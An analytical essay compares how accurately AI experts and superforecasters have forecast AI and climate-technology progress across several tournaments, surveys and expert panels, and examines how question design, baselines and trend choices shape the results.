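On climate technology, the experts' forecasts were further from the truth than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Facilities that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

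The superforecasters' median would have been closer for any hydrogen price above $4.00, the midpoint between the two medians, and for any carbon capture figure below 0.46 million tonnes. On all six of these questions, two on climate and four on AI, the experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters did. The experts were more accurate when a technology moved faster than most people expected, and less accurate when it moved more slowly.

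This pattern could mean that the experts' success on AI was luck rather than skill. People who work on a technology, or worry about it, may tend to expect more from it, and AI happened to advance very quickly in those three years. How the tournament recruited its experts makes this more plausible. Commenters on the institute's announcement, citing the full study, point out that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

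There is also some evidence that experts learned faster. The AI blog Planned Obsolescence reports that in mid-2021, at the start of the Hypermind contest that Jacob Steinhardt followed, superforecasters expected the best scores in June 2022 to be about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50% and 68%. Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than they did. A year later, he made new forecasts for July 2023, and the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. The superforecasters in the institute's tournament were still revising their forecasts in October 2022, so they could have seen the same jump in scores, yet they underestimated both benchmarks again.

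One researcher's forecasts are weak evidence about AI experts in general, but they suggest that knowing the field can help someone judge whether a sudden jump is a fluke or the start of a trend. A tournament could separate this knowledge from enthusiasm about AI only if it included AI questions on which progress turned out to be slow.

The two groups were also less distinct than their labels suggest. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he seemed to know as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with. If many superforecasters had studied AI as closely as he had, the comparison would understate the value of expertise. The low probabilities in the table suggest that most had not, or that they had reached different conclusions than he did.

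### Two rules that individuals could not beat

The institute compared its participants with two mechanical rules, one that always forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters, including superforecasters and experts, did not beat either rule.

The many rare events and slow-moving quantities in the question set helped the rules, but individual inconsistency probably played a part as well. For a group forecasting a quantity, the average squared error of its members has two components:

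average squared error = (error of the group's mean forecast)² + (spread of forecasts around that mean)²

where the spread is the standard deviation. Suppose a quantity stands at 100 and rises by 2 a year. After two years it is 104, and the no-change rule has a squared error of 4² = 16. A group of forecasters whose mean is exactly 104, but whose individual forecasts have a spread of 6, averages 36. Its typical member loses to a rule that knows nothing, even though the group as a whole is perfectly right.

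The tournament's results fit this account. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts, which removes most of the spread, improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The institute found weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

The spread of forecasts within each group can also affect the comparison, because it worsens individual scores even when the group's middle forecast is accurate. A group whose members come to agree through discussion will look better on individual scores unless they agree on something badly wrong. On the question of when advanced AI would arrive, the spread of the superforecasters' forecasts shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread of the AI experts' forecasts grew by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered that question, so one or two people could have caused the increase.

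Whether the no-change rule beats the forecasters depends on the deadline and on how fast the quantity changes. In the invented example, the rule's error grows by 2 each year and matches the forecasters' error after three years. If the quantity changed ten times as fast, the forecasters would overtake the rule in less than four months. The best score on MATH rose from about 7% in January 2021 to 50% in June 2022, or roughly 30 points a year. At that rate, even forecasters with a spread of 15 points around the right answer would beat a no-change forecast within six months.

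Extending the trend would have been better for MATH, but only with the right data. When the benchmark's designers released it, they observed that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and anyone extending that trend would have predicted little progress. Someone who drew a line through the scores of January 2021 and June 2022 would have predicted a perfect score by early 2024. Anyone applying the rule has to choose the period over which to measure the trend, and that choice matters a great deal in a field that has just sped up.

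Short deadlines favour generalists, the more cautious group, only if the quantity being forecast changes little before the deadline. The tournament's benchmark questions all had deadlines less than three years away, but AI test scores changed a lot in that time, and the experts won every question. The hydrogen industry did not cut its costs as the experts expected over the same period.

Short-deadline questions also did little to settle the dispute over long-term AI risk. AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. But the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts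 for the long run but not for the short run. If worried and unworried participants make similar forecasts for the next two years, the outcomes can't show which group is right about the century.

### The cost of the largest training run

The tournament's forecasts of what the largest AI experiment would cost show how a habit that usually serves forecasters well can fail. For the computing cost by the end of 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*. The experts' figure covers experts of every kind, because only five or six AI experts answered. The research group Epoch estimated that the largest run of 2023 cost about $60 million, so the superforecasters' median was already too low a year before the deadline, and the experts' median for 2024 matched what had been spent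 in 2023.

Many participants started from current training costs and applied a modest multiplier. Their teams argued that these costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, that large technology companies were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of text would keep models from growing. One team expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla, an existing Google DeepMind model. Participants with higher forecasts instead considered what a rich company might be willing to pay. Cotra had used that approach in 2020 to arrive at $1 billion for 2025, although by 2022 she considered that less likely.

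A careful forecaster who starts from the current value needs to know what it is. On a related question about the price of computing power, some participants used old data and unknowingly predicted that the lowest future price would be higher than one already available. Someone who buys chips for a living would probably avoid this mistake. Most of the difference between Cotra's figure and the superforecasters' arose because the question was about a chip's retail price at release, while her model allowed for the discounts that large companies get.

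A third AI question was about how much more efficiently developers could train a system to classify images. The answer was to come from a public table kept by OpenAI, and one team noticed that nobody had submitted anything to it. Some participants therefore allowed for no recorded improvement. That was sensible, but it meant their forecasts were about whether the table would be updated as much as about AI. If a source goes out of date, a forecast of no change can beat one from an expert who correctly foresees progress in the field.

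Discussion may have reduced the experts' lead on training costs. A commenter on the Planned Obsolescence post who had gone through the full tournament report noted that the experts started with much higher forecasts and lowered them after talking to the superforecasters, who raised theirs by less. The experts' final forecasts were therefore probably worse than their first ones, and the gap would have been wider if the groups had been kept apart. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that neither group persuaded the other much about the risks themselves.

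### Different kinds of AI question

An earlier tournament did include AI questions on which progress was slow. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had resolved clearly by June 2023. The tournament did not compare experts with generalists, so its results show only where the Metaculus crowd as a whole went wrong.

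For each question, Prieto found the percentile of the crowd's final forecast at which the true value fell. If a crowd leans neither way, those percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. They did so across all the questions combined, and Prieto found no sign that the crowd expected too much or too little overall, but the individual categories looked different.

| Category | What the questions asked about | The crowd's forecasts |
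|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best scores on machine learning tests | Too low |
| Computing | Chip performance per dollar, power of the largest supercomputers | Too high |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a subfield | Too high |
| Economy | Value of technology companies and their share of the stock market | Slightly too high, perhaps by chance |

The errors cancelled out. A forecaster who was bolder than the crowd would have gained on benchmarks and lost on publications. If AI experts are usually the bolder group, their lead in the institute's tournament may not extend beyond benchmarks and mathematics contests to AI questions in general.

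Some of the slower indicators may have little to do with AI. Prieto points out that the supercomputers in the rankings mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest had no graphics processors, the chips that AI developers use. The number of papers posted in six months may depend on conference deadlines. Removing such questions would be reasonable, but it would also eliminate many on which cautious forecasts were more accurate.

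Forecasts on the same subject can err in opposite directions. Metaculus forecasters expected too much progress in computing, while participants in the institute's tournament expected too little, both in spending on the largest training run and in the price of computing power. One reason is that "computing" covers both supercomputer rankings and the budgets of AI companies, which can move differently. The period also mattered, because most of the Metaculus questions came due before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 or soon after it. A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus had found weak signs that the crowd overestimated the speed of progress. Using those results to correct later benchmark forecasts would have made the forecasts worse.

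The crowd's mistakes were large in both directions. When a forecast was too optimistic, the true value was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. On a logarithmic score where zero means no better than chance, the crowd averaged 0.70 on the AI questions, compared with 2.17 on all Metaculus questions of the same type. Either the AI questions were harder or the forecasters put less effort into them.

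Top Metaculus users and AI safety experts together answered a smaller set of questions from late 2019 and early 2020. They averaged 1.77 on the 11 numerical questions that resolved, much better than 0.70. Because the questions were different, the better score could equally reflect easier questions or unusual skill in this mix of experts and generalists.

Prieto found no sign that accuracy fell as deadlines lengthened, even after controlling for category. But the resolved questions covered a narrow range, and the comparison was mostly between deadlines under a year and deadlines of about two years. The estimate was also too imprecise to rule out a large decline. If Prieto measured time in days, as seems likely, the margin of error includes a fall in score of about 0.7 for each additional year, which would eliminate the crowd's entire advantage over chance. These results don't establish that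 a forecast for eight years ahead is as good as one for two.

### What the questions due in 2030 could add

The next large group of questions from the institute's tournament will resolve in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. Several repeat quantities that participants also forecast for 2024, including training costs, the price of hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air, so the institute can compare accuracy on the same subject at two deadlines. If the experts lead on training costs at both dates and the superforecasters lead on hydrogen at both, the subject probably matters more than the deadline. If the climate experts overtake the superforecasters by 2030, they may have been right about the direction of change and wrong only about the timing.

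Both groups have probably forecast far too little growth in training costs. Their medians for 2030 were between about $100 million and $180 million. Extrapolating Epoch's 2023 figure at its range of 34% to 91% growth a year gives between about $470 million and $5.6 billion. The experts will presumably win again, but only because their forecasts were higher and therefore slightly less wrong.

Other questions can produce a clear result only if something dramatic happens. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, although only five AI experts answered. The superforecasters will lead by 0.008 on the Brier score if he does not, while the experts will lead by 0.152, 19 times as much, if he does. The result also depends on Bostrom's own standards for general intelligence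 and on whether he states his view publicly.

The question about when advanced AI will arrive requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test against skilled questioners, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, while the AI experts' was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2100. A system that met all four conditions in 2028 would arrive one year before the experts' range and seven years before the superforecasters'. If no such system has appeared by 2030, the question will stay open.

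Both groups made all of these forecasts in the same few months of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Later results will show how accurate the forecasts are over a longer period, but they won't provide a second test of how each group judges the field.

The 2030 list covers a wider range of subjects than the four AI questions with published results in 2025, which were all about tests and a contest. It includes US spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. Employment and national output usually change slowly, and many things besides AI affect them, so the superforecasters could do well on these questions even if they were wrong about every benchmark.

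## Expert panels and surveys: benchmark scores against real-world use

The best score on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, was 19% in April 2025, about 41% at the end of that year and 94% by September 2026. Question writers like scores of this kind because a question can name a source, here the research group Epoch AI, and a date, and because the scores change enough within a year to separate good forecasts from bad ones.

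How widely people use AI is harder to ask about. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted forecasts of the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide. Nobody reports that figure officially, so Murphy and colleagues, who run the institute's monthly panel, estimated a starting value of 0.27% themselves. They also asked about AI in school lessons, but left the question out of their analysis because many respondents had misunderstood it. Another question asked what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would engage with AI, and someone will have to repeat an earlier study to find the answer. According to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), some panellists objected that scientists may stop mentioning AI in their abstracts once everyone uses it, which could lower the measured share.

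AI's effects are even harder to isolate. The panel forecast the number of white-collar jobs in the United States, which could fall because of a recession rather than AI.

Benchmark scores can also depend on who runs the test and when. OpenAI's own tests gave its o3 model about 25% on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI measured about 19%. OSWorld's designers changed most of its simple computer tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites. These problems usually change a score by some number of points, but a dispute over what counts as an AI-discovered drug, which several panellists raised, could make the answer several times larger or smaller.

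### Capability and diffusion

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that capability (what AI systems can do) and diffusion (how far people have adopted the technology and reorganised their work around it) move at different speeds, which is a reason to separate questions about benchmark scores from questions about real-world use. Researchers can improve a model in months, but companies then have to build reliable products, customers have to adopt them, and organisations have to change their habits and rules. Electricity is one of their examples. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their factories to suit them. Benchmarks measure only the start of this process. A model that passes a bar exam may be of limited use to a law firm, because lawyers' daily work is different from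 answering exam questions.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who is also on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, takes a similar view. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges.

The best reply is that AI companies can be the first to use their own systems. If AI systems take over much of AI research, they could speed up progress without waiting for hospitals or law firms to change. Sufficiently capable systems might then do much of the slow work of fitting AI into other organisations. *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario, describes such an acceleration. A more modest reply is that AI spreads through devices and programs people already have, whereas a factory owner had to buy and install a motor. As one panellist put it, "you don't 'go to AI', your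 software already has AI". Other panellists answered that people still have to change how they work, and that few organisations do so quickly.

The right mix of questions depends on this dispute, so an organiser has to lean towards one side when choosing them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, benchmark questions are a poor test of who can forecast how AI will be used, and a fair set needs many separate questions on adoption. If the *AI 2027* scenario is roughly right, a few benchmarks of AI research ability may be the best early sign of everything else.

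### What the panel asks, and where the groups disagree

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in June 2025 and will run for at least three years. Most of its monthly surveys have five or six questions. Over the first three surveys, 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public took part. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, with further prizes for accuracy.

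The organisers looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, but some groups responded more often than others. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the original invitees but 28% of respondents, while employees of the top AI companies made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. Weighting the answers to correct for this hardly changed the medians.

Murphy and colleagues use five categories of question. The 15 questions they analysed from the first three waves fall into them roughly as follows, though a few could go in more than one.

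| Category | Questions in the first three waves |
|---|---|
| Inputs | AI's share of US electricity; private investment in AI |
| Capabilities | FrontierMath; help in solving a Millennium Prize Problem; AI's remaining cognitive limitations; open against proprietary models |
| Adoption | Driverless ride-hailing trips; AI in scientific papers; sales of AI-discovered drugs; work hours assisted by AI; AI companionship; barriers to adoption |
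| Impacts | Jobs by type of occupation |
| Scenarios | Overall speed of progress; AI's importance compared with past technologies |

This set does not lean towards benchmarks. At most two of the 15 questions depend on test scores, and adoption is the largest category.

Later waves varied more in topic. The fourth, in late 2025, included questions on a programming benchmark, data-centre capacity and three aspects of technology companies: their hiring of junior staff, their value per employee, and when firms with five or fewer employees would be worth $10 billion. The fifth included a question on when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which the superforecasters themselves answered. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes the institute's account of their answers. Other waves in 2026 covered robotics, security and the economy, and the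 eighth, in April and May, was mostly about advanced AI and its long-term effects.

Experts and superforecasters gave similar medians on FrontierMath, work hours, scientific papers and investment. The table compares their medians on other questions, including some from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (eighth wave) and *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (fourth wave).

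| Type | Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | AI's share of US electricity, 2030 | 7% | 6% |
| Input | Capacity of the largest data centres, 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW |
| Capability | AI helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| Capability | AI reliably completes 8-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 |
| Adoption | Driverless share of ride-hailing trips, 2027 | 7% | 2% |
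| Adoption | Driverless share of ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 20% | 8% |
| Adoption | AI-discovered drugs' share of new drug sales, 2040 | 25% | 45% |
| Impact | Junior share of new hires at large technology companies, 2040 | 7.8% | 10% |

The two largest gaps between experts and superforecasters are both on adoption. Experts expected far more driverless trips, while superforecasters expected far more revenue from AI-discovered drugs. On capability, the medians were almost the same or the superforecasters predicted more progress, although a benchmark-heavy question set might seem to favour experts.

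Murphy and colleagues compared the panel's experts and superforecasters on 68 forecasts for which a higher or lower number clearly implied more AI progress. They found no significant difference on 69%. Experts expected more progress on 26% (about 18 forecasts) and superforecasters on 4% (about three). But the 68 forecasts came from only 14 questions, because people gave several dates and percentiles for each. The driverless-car question supplied six of the 18 forecasts on which experts expected more progress, and the drug question for 2040 supplied all three on which superforecasters did. Two adoption questions therefore account for nine of the 21 significant differences, which the summary percentages don't show.

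Forecasts varied much more within each group than between groups. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least a 50% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and another quarter gave it 10% or less. An expert's field explained little of this variation. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy specialists in pairs and found significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce, although these subgroups were small.

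### Outcomes so far

Most of the early results concern capability, which the forecasts underestimated. On FrontierMath, the median expert expected a score of 31% at the end of 2025, 55% at the end of 2027 and 75% at the end of 2030. The score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, just inside the range to which the median expert gave a 50% chance. By September 2026 it was 94%, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The median expert had given only a 25% chance that the score would pass 93% by the end of 2030. The superforecasters had predicted similar scores, so the result does not show which group forecasts better.

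Experts also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. For its hardest problems, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. A reader of the institute's post noted that this part of the test had only 15 problems. If so, the two scores may differ by only three problems, since 33% is five problems and 53% is eight. The reader added that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them, so some of the jump came from one model solving problems that others had already solved separately. With so few problems, a score near 33% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points as a measure of general ability.

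The eighth wave covered time horizons, the evaluation group METR's measure of the longest software tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model's time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. Todd wrote in October that his forecast of six hours by the end of the year seemed on track. If he is right, both medians were far too low, and the superforecasters' was only 0.1 hours closer.

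These outcomes arrived early partly because of how organisers write benchmark questions. The questions usually ask for the highest score that any model has reached by a certain date, and that score can only rise. Suppose one group predicts 30% by 2030 and another predicts 60%. Once the score passes 45%, the second group will be closer whatever happens next, and this can be clear years before the deadline. If progress stalls at 35%, nobody can be sure that the first group was closer until 2030. Early benchmark results will therefore mostly show that some forecasts were too low. A question about a share of trips or drug sales in a particular year has no such early answer. The panel may have asked few benchmark questions, but they supply a large part of the evidence so far.

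In the clearest adoption result, the median expert in 2025 expected AI to assist with 4% of US work hours that year, and the superforecasters' forecasts were similar. Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%, so both groups appear to have underestimated use again. But they may have overestimated its growth, because respondents started from a 2% baseline that a change of method later raised to 4.1%. If the 5.7% comes from the newer method, use rose by only about 40%, while the experts had expected it to double.

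The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical questions, each with a $1 million prize. The wording of the forecasting question about them may matter more than the mathematics. Todd reports that AI solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. The median expert had given a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by the end of 2027. Todd, whose benchmark forecasts had been bolder than most of the panel's, gave 7%.

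Yet the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve No. As Mayland explained to the Forecasting Research Institute, the panel counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute does, and Clay waits at least two years after a solution is published. Because he had found this rule, he put 2% on 2027 and 40% on 2030. A No gives him a Brier score of 0.0004 and the median expert 0.01. If the panel had asked whether AI would find a solution by then, the same forecasts would have scored 0.96 and 0.81. His careful reading of the rules will earn him the better score for 2027, even though AI solved the problem in time. For 2030, the experts' and superforecasters' medians are a tenth of a percentage point apart, so that question will not distinguish the two groups either.

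Murphy and colleagues plan to compare the groups' accuracy as questions resolve. The institute had apparently not published such a comparison by autumn 2026, so the evidence so far consists of individual outcomes compared with median forecasts.

### The AI Digest survey

A separate survey gives better evidence on which types of question are hard, although it did not compare experts with generalists. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast the coming year, and 421 did. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior AI professionals who expected very rapid progress. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half thought machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

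About half the questions were on benchmarks related to AI research, because the organisers wanted to track the kind of future *AI 2027* describes. The rest covered risks, revenue and public opinion. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
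| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
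| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks and reasonably close on two more. Across all five benchmarks, the ranges contained the outcome about 81% of the time, almost exactly as often as they should have. For revenue, they contained it only 58% of the time.

The benchmark forecasts look less impressive when measured by the change over the year. Respondents expected a 27-point rise on Cybench, where scores rose by 47 points, and a 16-point rise on SWE-bench Verified, where scores rose by 9. Some had assumed that companies would hesitate to publish high scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, for fear of attracting scrutiny, so they were forecasting what companies would report as well as what models could do.

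The median forecasts on the real-world questions missed in both directions. Revenue was nearly double its median forecast, while public concern was less than a third of its own. Lowering the forecasts on the assumption that people who work on AI overestimate its effects would have improved the public concern forecast but worsened the revenue forecast. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a round number for public concern, so that error may reflect little more than a lack of effort.

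The survey also included questions about OpenAI's own ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. OpenAI had removed a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework in April 2025, so that question could not be resolved. OpenAI's decisions about its own ratings and framework settled or removed each of these questions, which is a risk with many measures of AI's impact.

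Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark scores slightly less accurately than those who expected such machines later, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. As Epoch AI points out, someone who expects benchmark scores to rise sharply can still think advanced AI is far away if they doubt that the scores mean much.

The panel's experts forecast FrontierMath scores less accurately than AI Digest's readers, even though they answered around the middle of 2025 and so had a shorter period to forecast. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 31%, and the readers' was 40%. Different starting values probably explain part of the gap, since AI Digest gave its readers OpenAI's figure of 24%, while the panel's organisers gave the experts Epoch AI's figure of 19%. Measured from those values, the readers still expected a larger rise,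 of 16 points compared with the experts' 12.

### Which trend continues

Many of the survey's respondents said they forecast revenue by extending the trend, but they still had to choose which trend to extend. The $4.7 billion baseline they were given was already out of date because it used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI later calculated that the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, which would give $12.8 billion or $19.2 billion from the corrected baseline. Revenue actually grew by a factor of 4.75, so their low growth assumptions explain more of the error than the outdated baseline does.

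The same problem came back a year later. Starting from $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, all of these rules continue a trend of some kind:

| Rule | Revenue at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Add the same number of dollars as in 2025 | $54bn |
| Double | $61bn |
| Triple | $91bn |
| Multiply by 4.75 again | $144bn |

According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, close to triple the starting figure (which also includes xAI, a much smaller company). The two companies passed $100 billion by July. Few companies of any size have ever grown as fast as the superforecasters predicted, but the forecast still implied slower growth than the two companies had just recorded. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies together was higher than any of the rules in the table would give, and he thinks it may prove too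 high.

Two reasonable rules for extrapolating private investment can give very different forecasts. One panellist calculated that a straight line through the past figures gave $242 billion in 2027 and $355 billion in 2030, while constant percentage growth gave $360 billion and $997 billion. The median expert predicted $200 billion and $260 billion, below even the straight line. Some panellists explained that they expected an investment bubble to burst.

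Forecasts from benchmark trends depend on the scale used as well as the period. The best FrontierMath score rose from about 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025, or 1.8 points a month. Extending that straight line gives about 34% at the end of 2025. But benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at the bottom and top and quickly in the middle, so many analysts instead extend the trend in the odds, which are the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved. The odds grew about 22-fold over those ten months, and continuing at that rate gives 77%. The actual score was 40.7%, much closer to the straight-line forecast. However, a straight line would have been badly wrong for 2026, when the score rose by more than 50 points in nine months.

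Todd says he made a related mistake in early 2025. AI progress had sped up the year before, and he could not tell whether the faster rate would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones. The faster rate continued. He also treated a rise from 10% to 12% as equal to one from 2% to 4%, although on a curve of this kind, the better comparison for 2% to 4% would have been a doubling from 10% to 20%.

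The panel's experts and superforecasters predicted much the same FrontierMath scores, even though the experts had knowledge of the field that might help someone choose between trends. An expert may know, for example, that a new training method caused the recent jump and can still produce further gains. Organisers also have to choose a trend when they score forecasters against a mechanical rule. An organiser who extends a straight line and one who extends a growth rate can reach opposite conclusions about whether forecasters beat "the trend".

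### Whether benchmarks have helped the experts

In the 2022 tournament they did, and a set with more benchmark questions would have increased the experts' lead.

The panel's results give little sign that this still holds. Both groups made similar forecasts on FrontierMath, and the superforecasters were slightly bolder on time horizons. In the earlier formula, the gap on benchmark questions is now close to zero. Adding more benchmark questions would shrink whatever overall lead one group gets from the other questions, but would not put the experts ahead.

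The superforecasters seem to have moved closer to the experts by revising their views. In both the first and eighth waves, panellists rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap in nine months. Conclusions about superforecasters based on their views in 2022 may therefore be out of date.

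Adoption questions do not reliably favour cautious forecasters either. Revenue grew faster than the superforecasters expected, and the use of AI at work appears to have done so too. However, revenue is an imperfect measure of diffusion, because a few software companies can spend heavily on AI while most workplaces hardly change. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about those workplaces.

Todd notes that AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment, as most forecasters expected. These outcomes therefore provide little evidence about which group is more accurate. White-collar employment may become a better test later. The median expert predicted that it would grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030, while the recent trend pointed to 6.8%. If AI continues to have little effect on hiring, anyone who extended the trend will beat the median expert.

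The driverless-car question is a better test of the two groups than any of the benchmarks, because the groups' forecasts are so far apart. But which group is more accurate may depend on the deadline. Mayland assumed that the driverless share of trips would double every year from 0.27%, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. If he is exactly right, the superforecasters' median of 2% will be almost perfect for 2027 and the experts' 7% will be far too high. For 2030, the experts' 20% will be close and the superforecasters' 8% will be less than half the true figure.

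## Who writes the questions

Murphy and colleagues chose ride-hailing trips for their question on driverless vehicles, but a team of transport economists might have asked about lorries. Question writers tend to share reading, colleagues and worries with a particular community. This can bias a question set because they choose topics that seem important to them, data sources they know and thresholds they find plausible.

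The question writers' influence is clearest in the choice of topics. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its panel's fourth wave, in late 2025, around the idea that AI systems will speed up AI research and so cause an explosion in their own capabilities. People who worry about advanced AI often discuss this idea, but a labour economist asked to write six questions about AI might never think of it. A focus on AI research could help the AI experts, who work in or near that field. But in this wave, the institute found that experts and superforecasters mostly gave similar forecasts.

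The choice of data source also matters. For the eighth wave, the institute used METR's time horizons, which AI safety researchers know well. An economist might have looked for payroll data on programmers instead. METR's measure could help AI experts who understand how the tests work. Murphy and colleagues report that several panellists skip questions on which they have inside information, so the measure could also exclude the best-informed experts. An employee of an AI company is more likely to have inside information about an unreleased model's test results than about drug sales.

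The panel forecast, for example, when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion. That threshold is at least $2 billion per employee, about 140 times the $14.2 million per employee at top AI companies in 2025. The institute presented the question alongside a conversation in which the economist Tyler Cowen predicted billion-dollar companies run by two or three people, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, agreed. Even with only two people, a billion-dollar company would be worth just $500 million per person. A question writer who often hears such predictions may find $2 billion reasonable, while others would think the question not worth including. Thresholds this extreme tend to help the generalists while the deadline is near, but this one will probably favour neither group at first, because the median expert and the median superforecaster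 both gave a 5% chance that it would be met by the end of 2027.

### Where the questions came from

Murphy and colleagues drew on the institute's own earlier research as well as the papers, platforms, advisers, panellists and public statements already mentioned. Anyone can also suggest a question through an online form. The published list of sources doesn't show how many questions came from each, so outsiders cannot tell how many originated with heads of AI companies and how many with economists.

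Panellists directly shaped at least two questions. In the first wave, the organisers asked them to describe AI's main cognitive limitations in their own words, then used the most common replies, such as made-up facts and a lack of long-term memory, as the options for a forecasting question in the second wave. They did the same with barriers to adoption in the next two waves. A limitation that only a few specialists recognised would probably not have made the list.

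The people behind the panel hold different views of AI. Eleven of the paper's 23 authors list the institute as their affiliation, and most of the others are university researchers. One author, Arvind Narayanan, argues in an essay with Sayash Kapoor that AI will spread slowly, though his authorship of the paper does not mean he wrote or approved any particular question. The data sources also vary. For the first three waves, the organisers planned to take answers from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, ride-hailing companies' financial reports, the Clay Mathematics Institute and Epoch AI.

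Funding comes from a smaller group. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the Metaculus questions and has close ties to effective altruism, helped pay for the panel. It also funded the survey on AI and the economy described in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Question sets with the same funder may have similar gaps, but a grant does not show that the funder chose the questions. Connacher Murphy, the first author of the panel's paper, wrote that the institute usually studies AI risks in separate projects, where it can recruit people who know a particular risk in detail. The panel's questions therefore focus less on catastrophe than its funder's interests might suggest.

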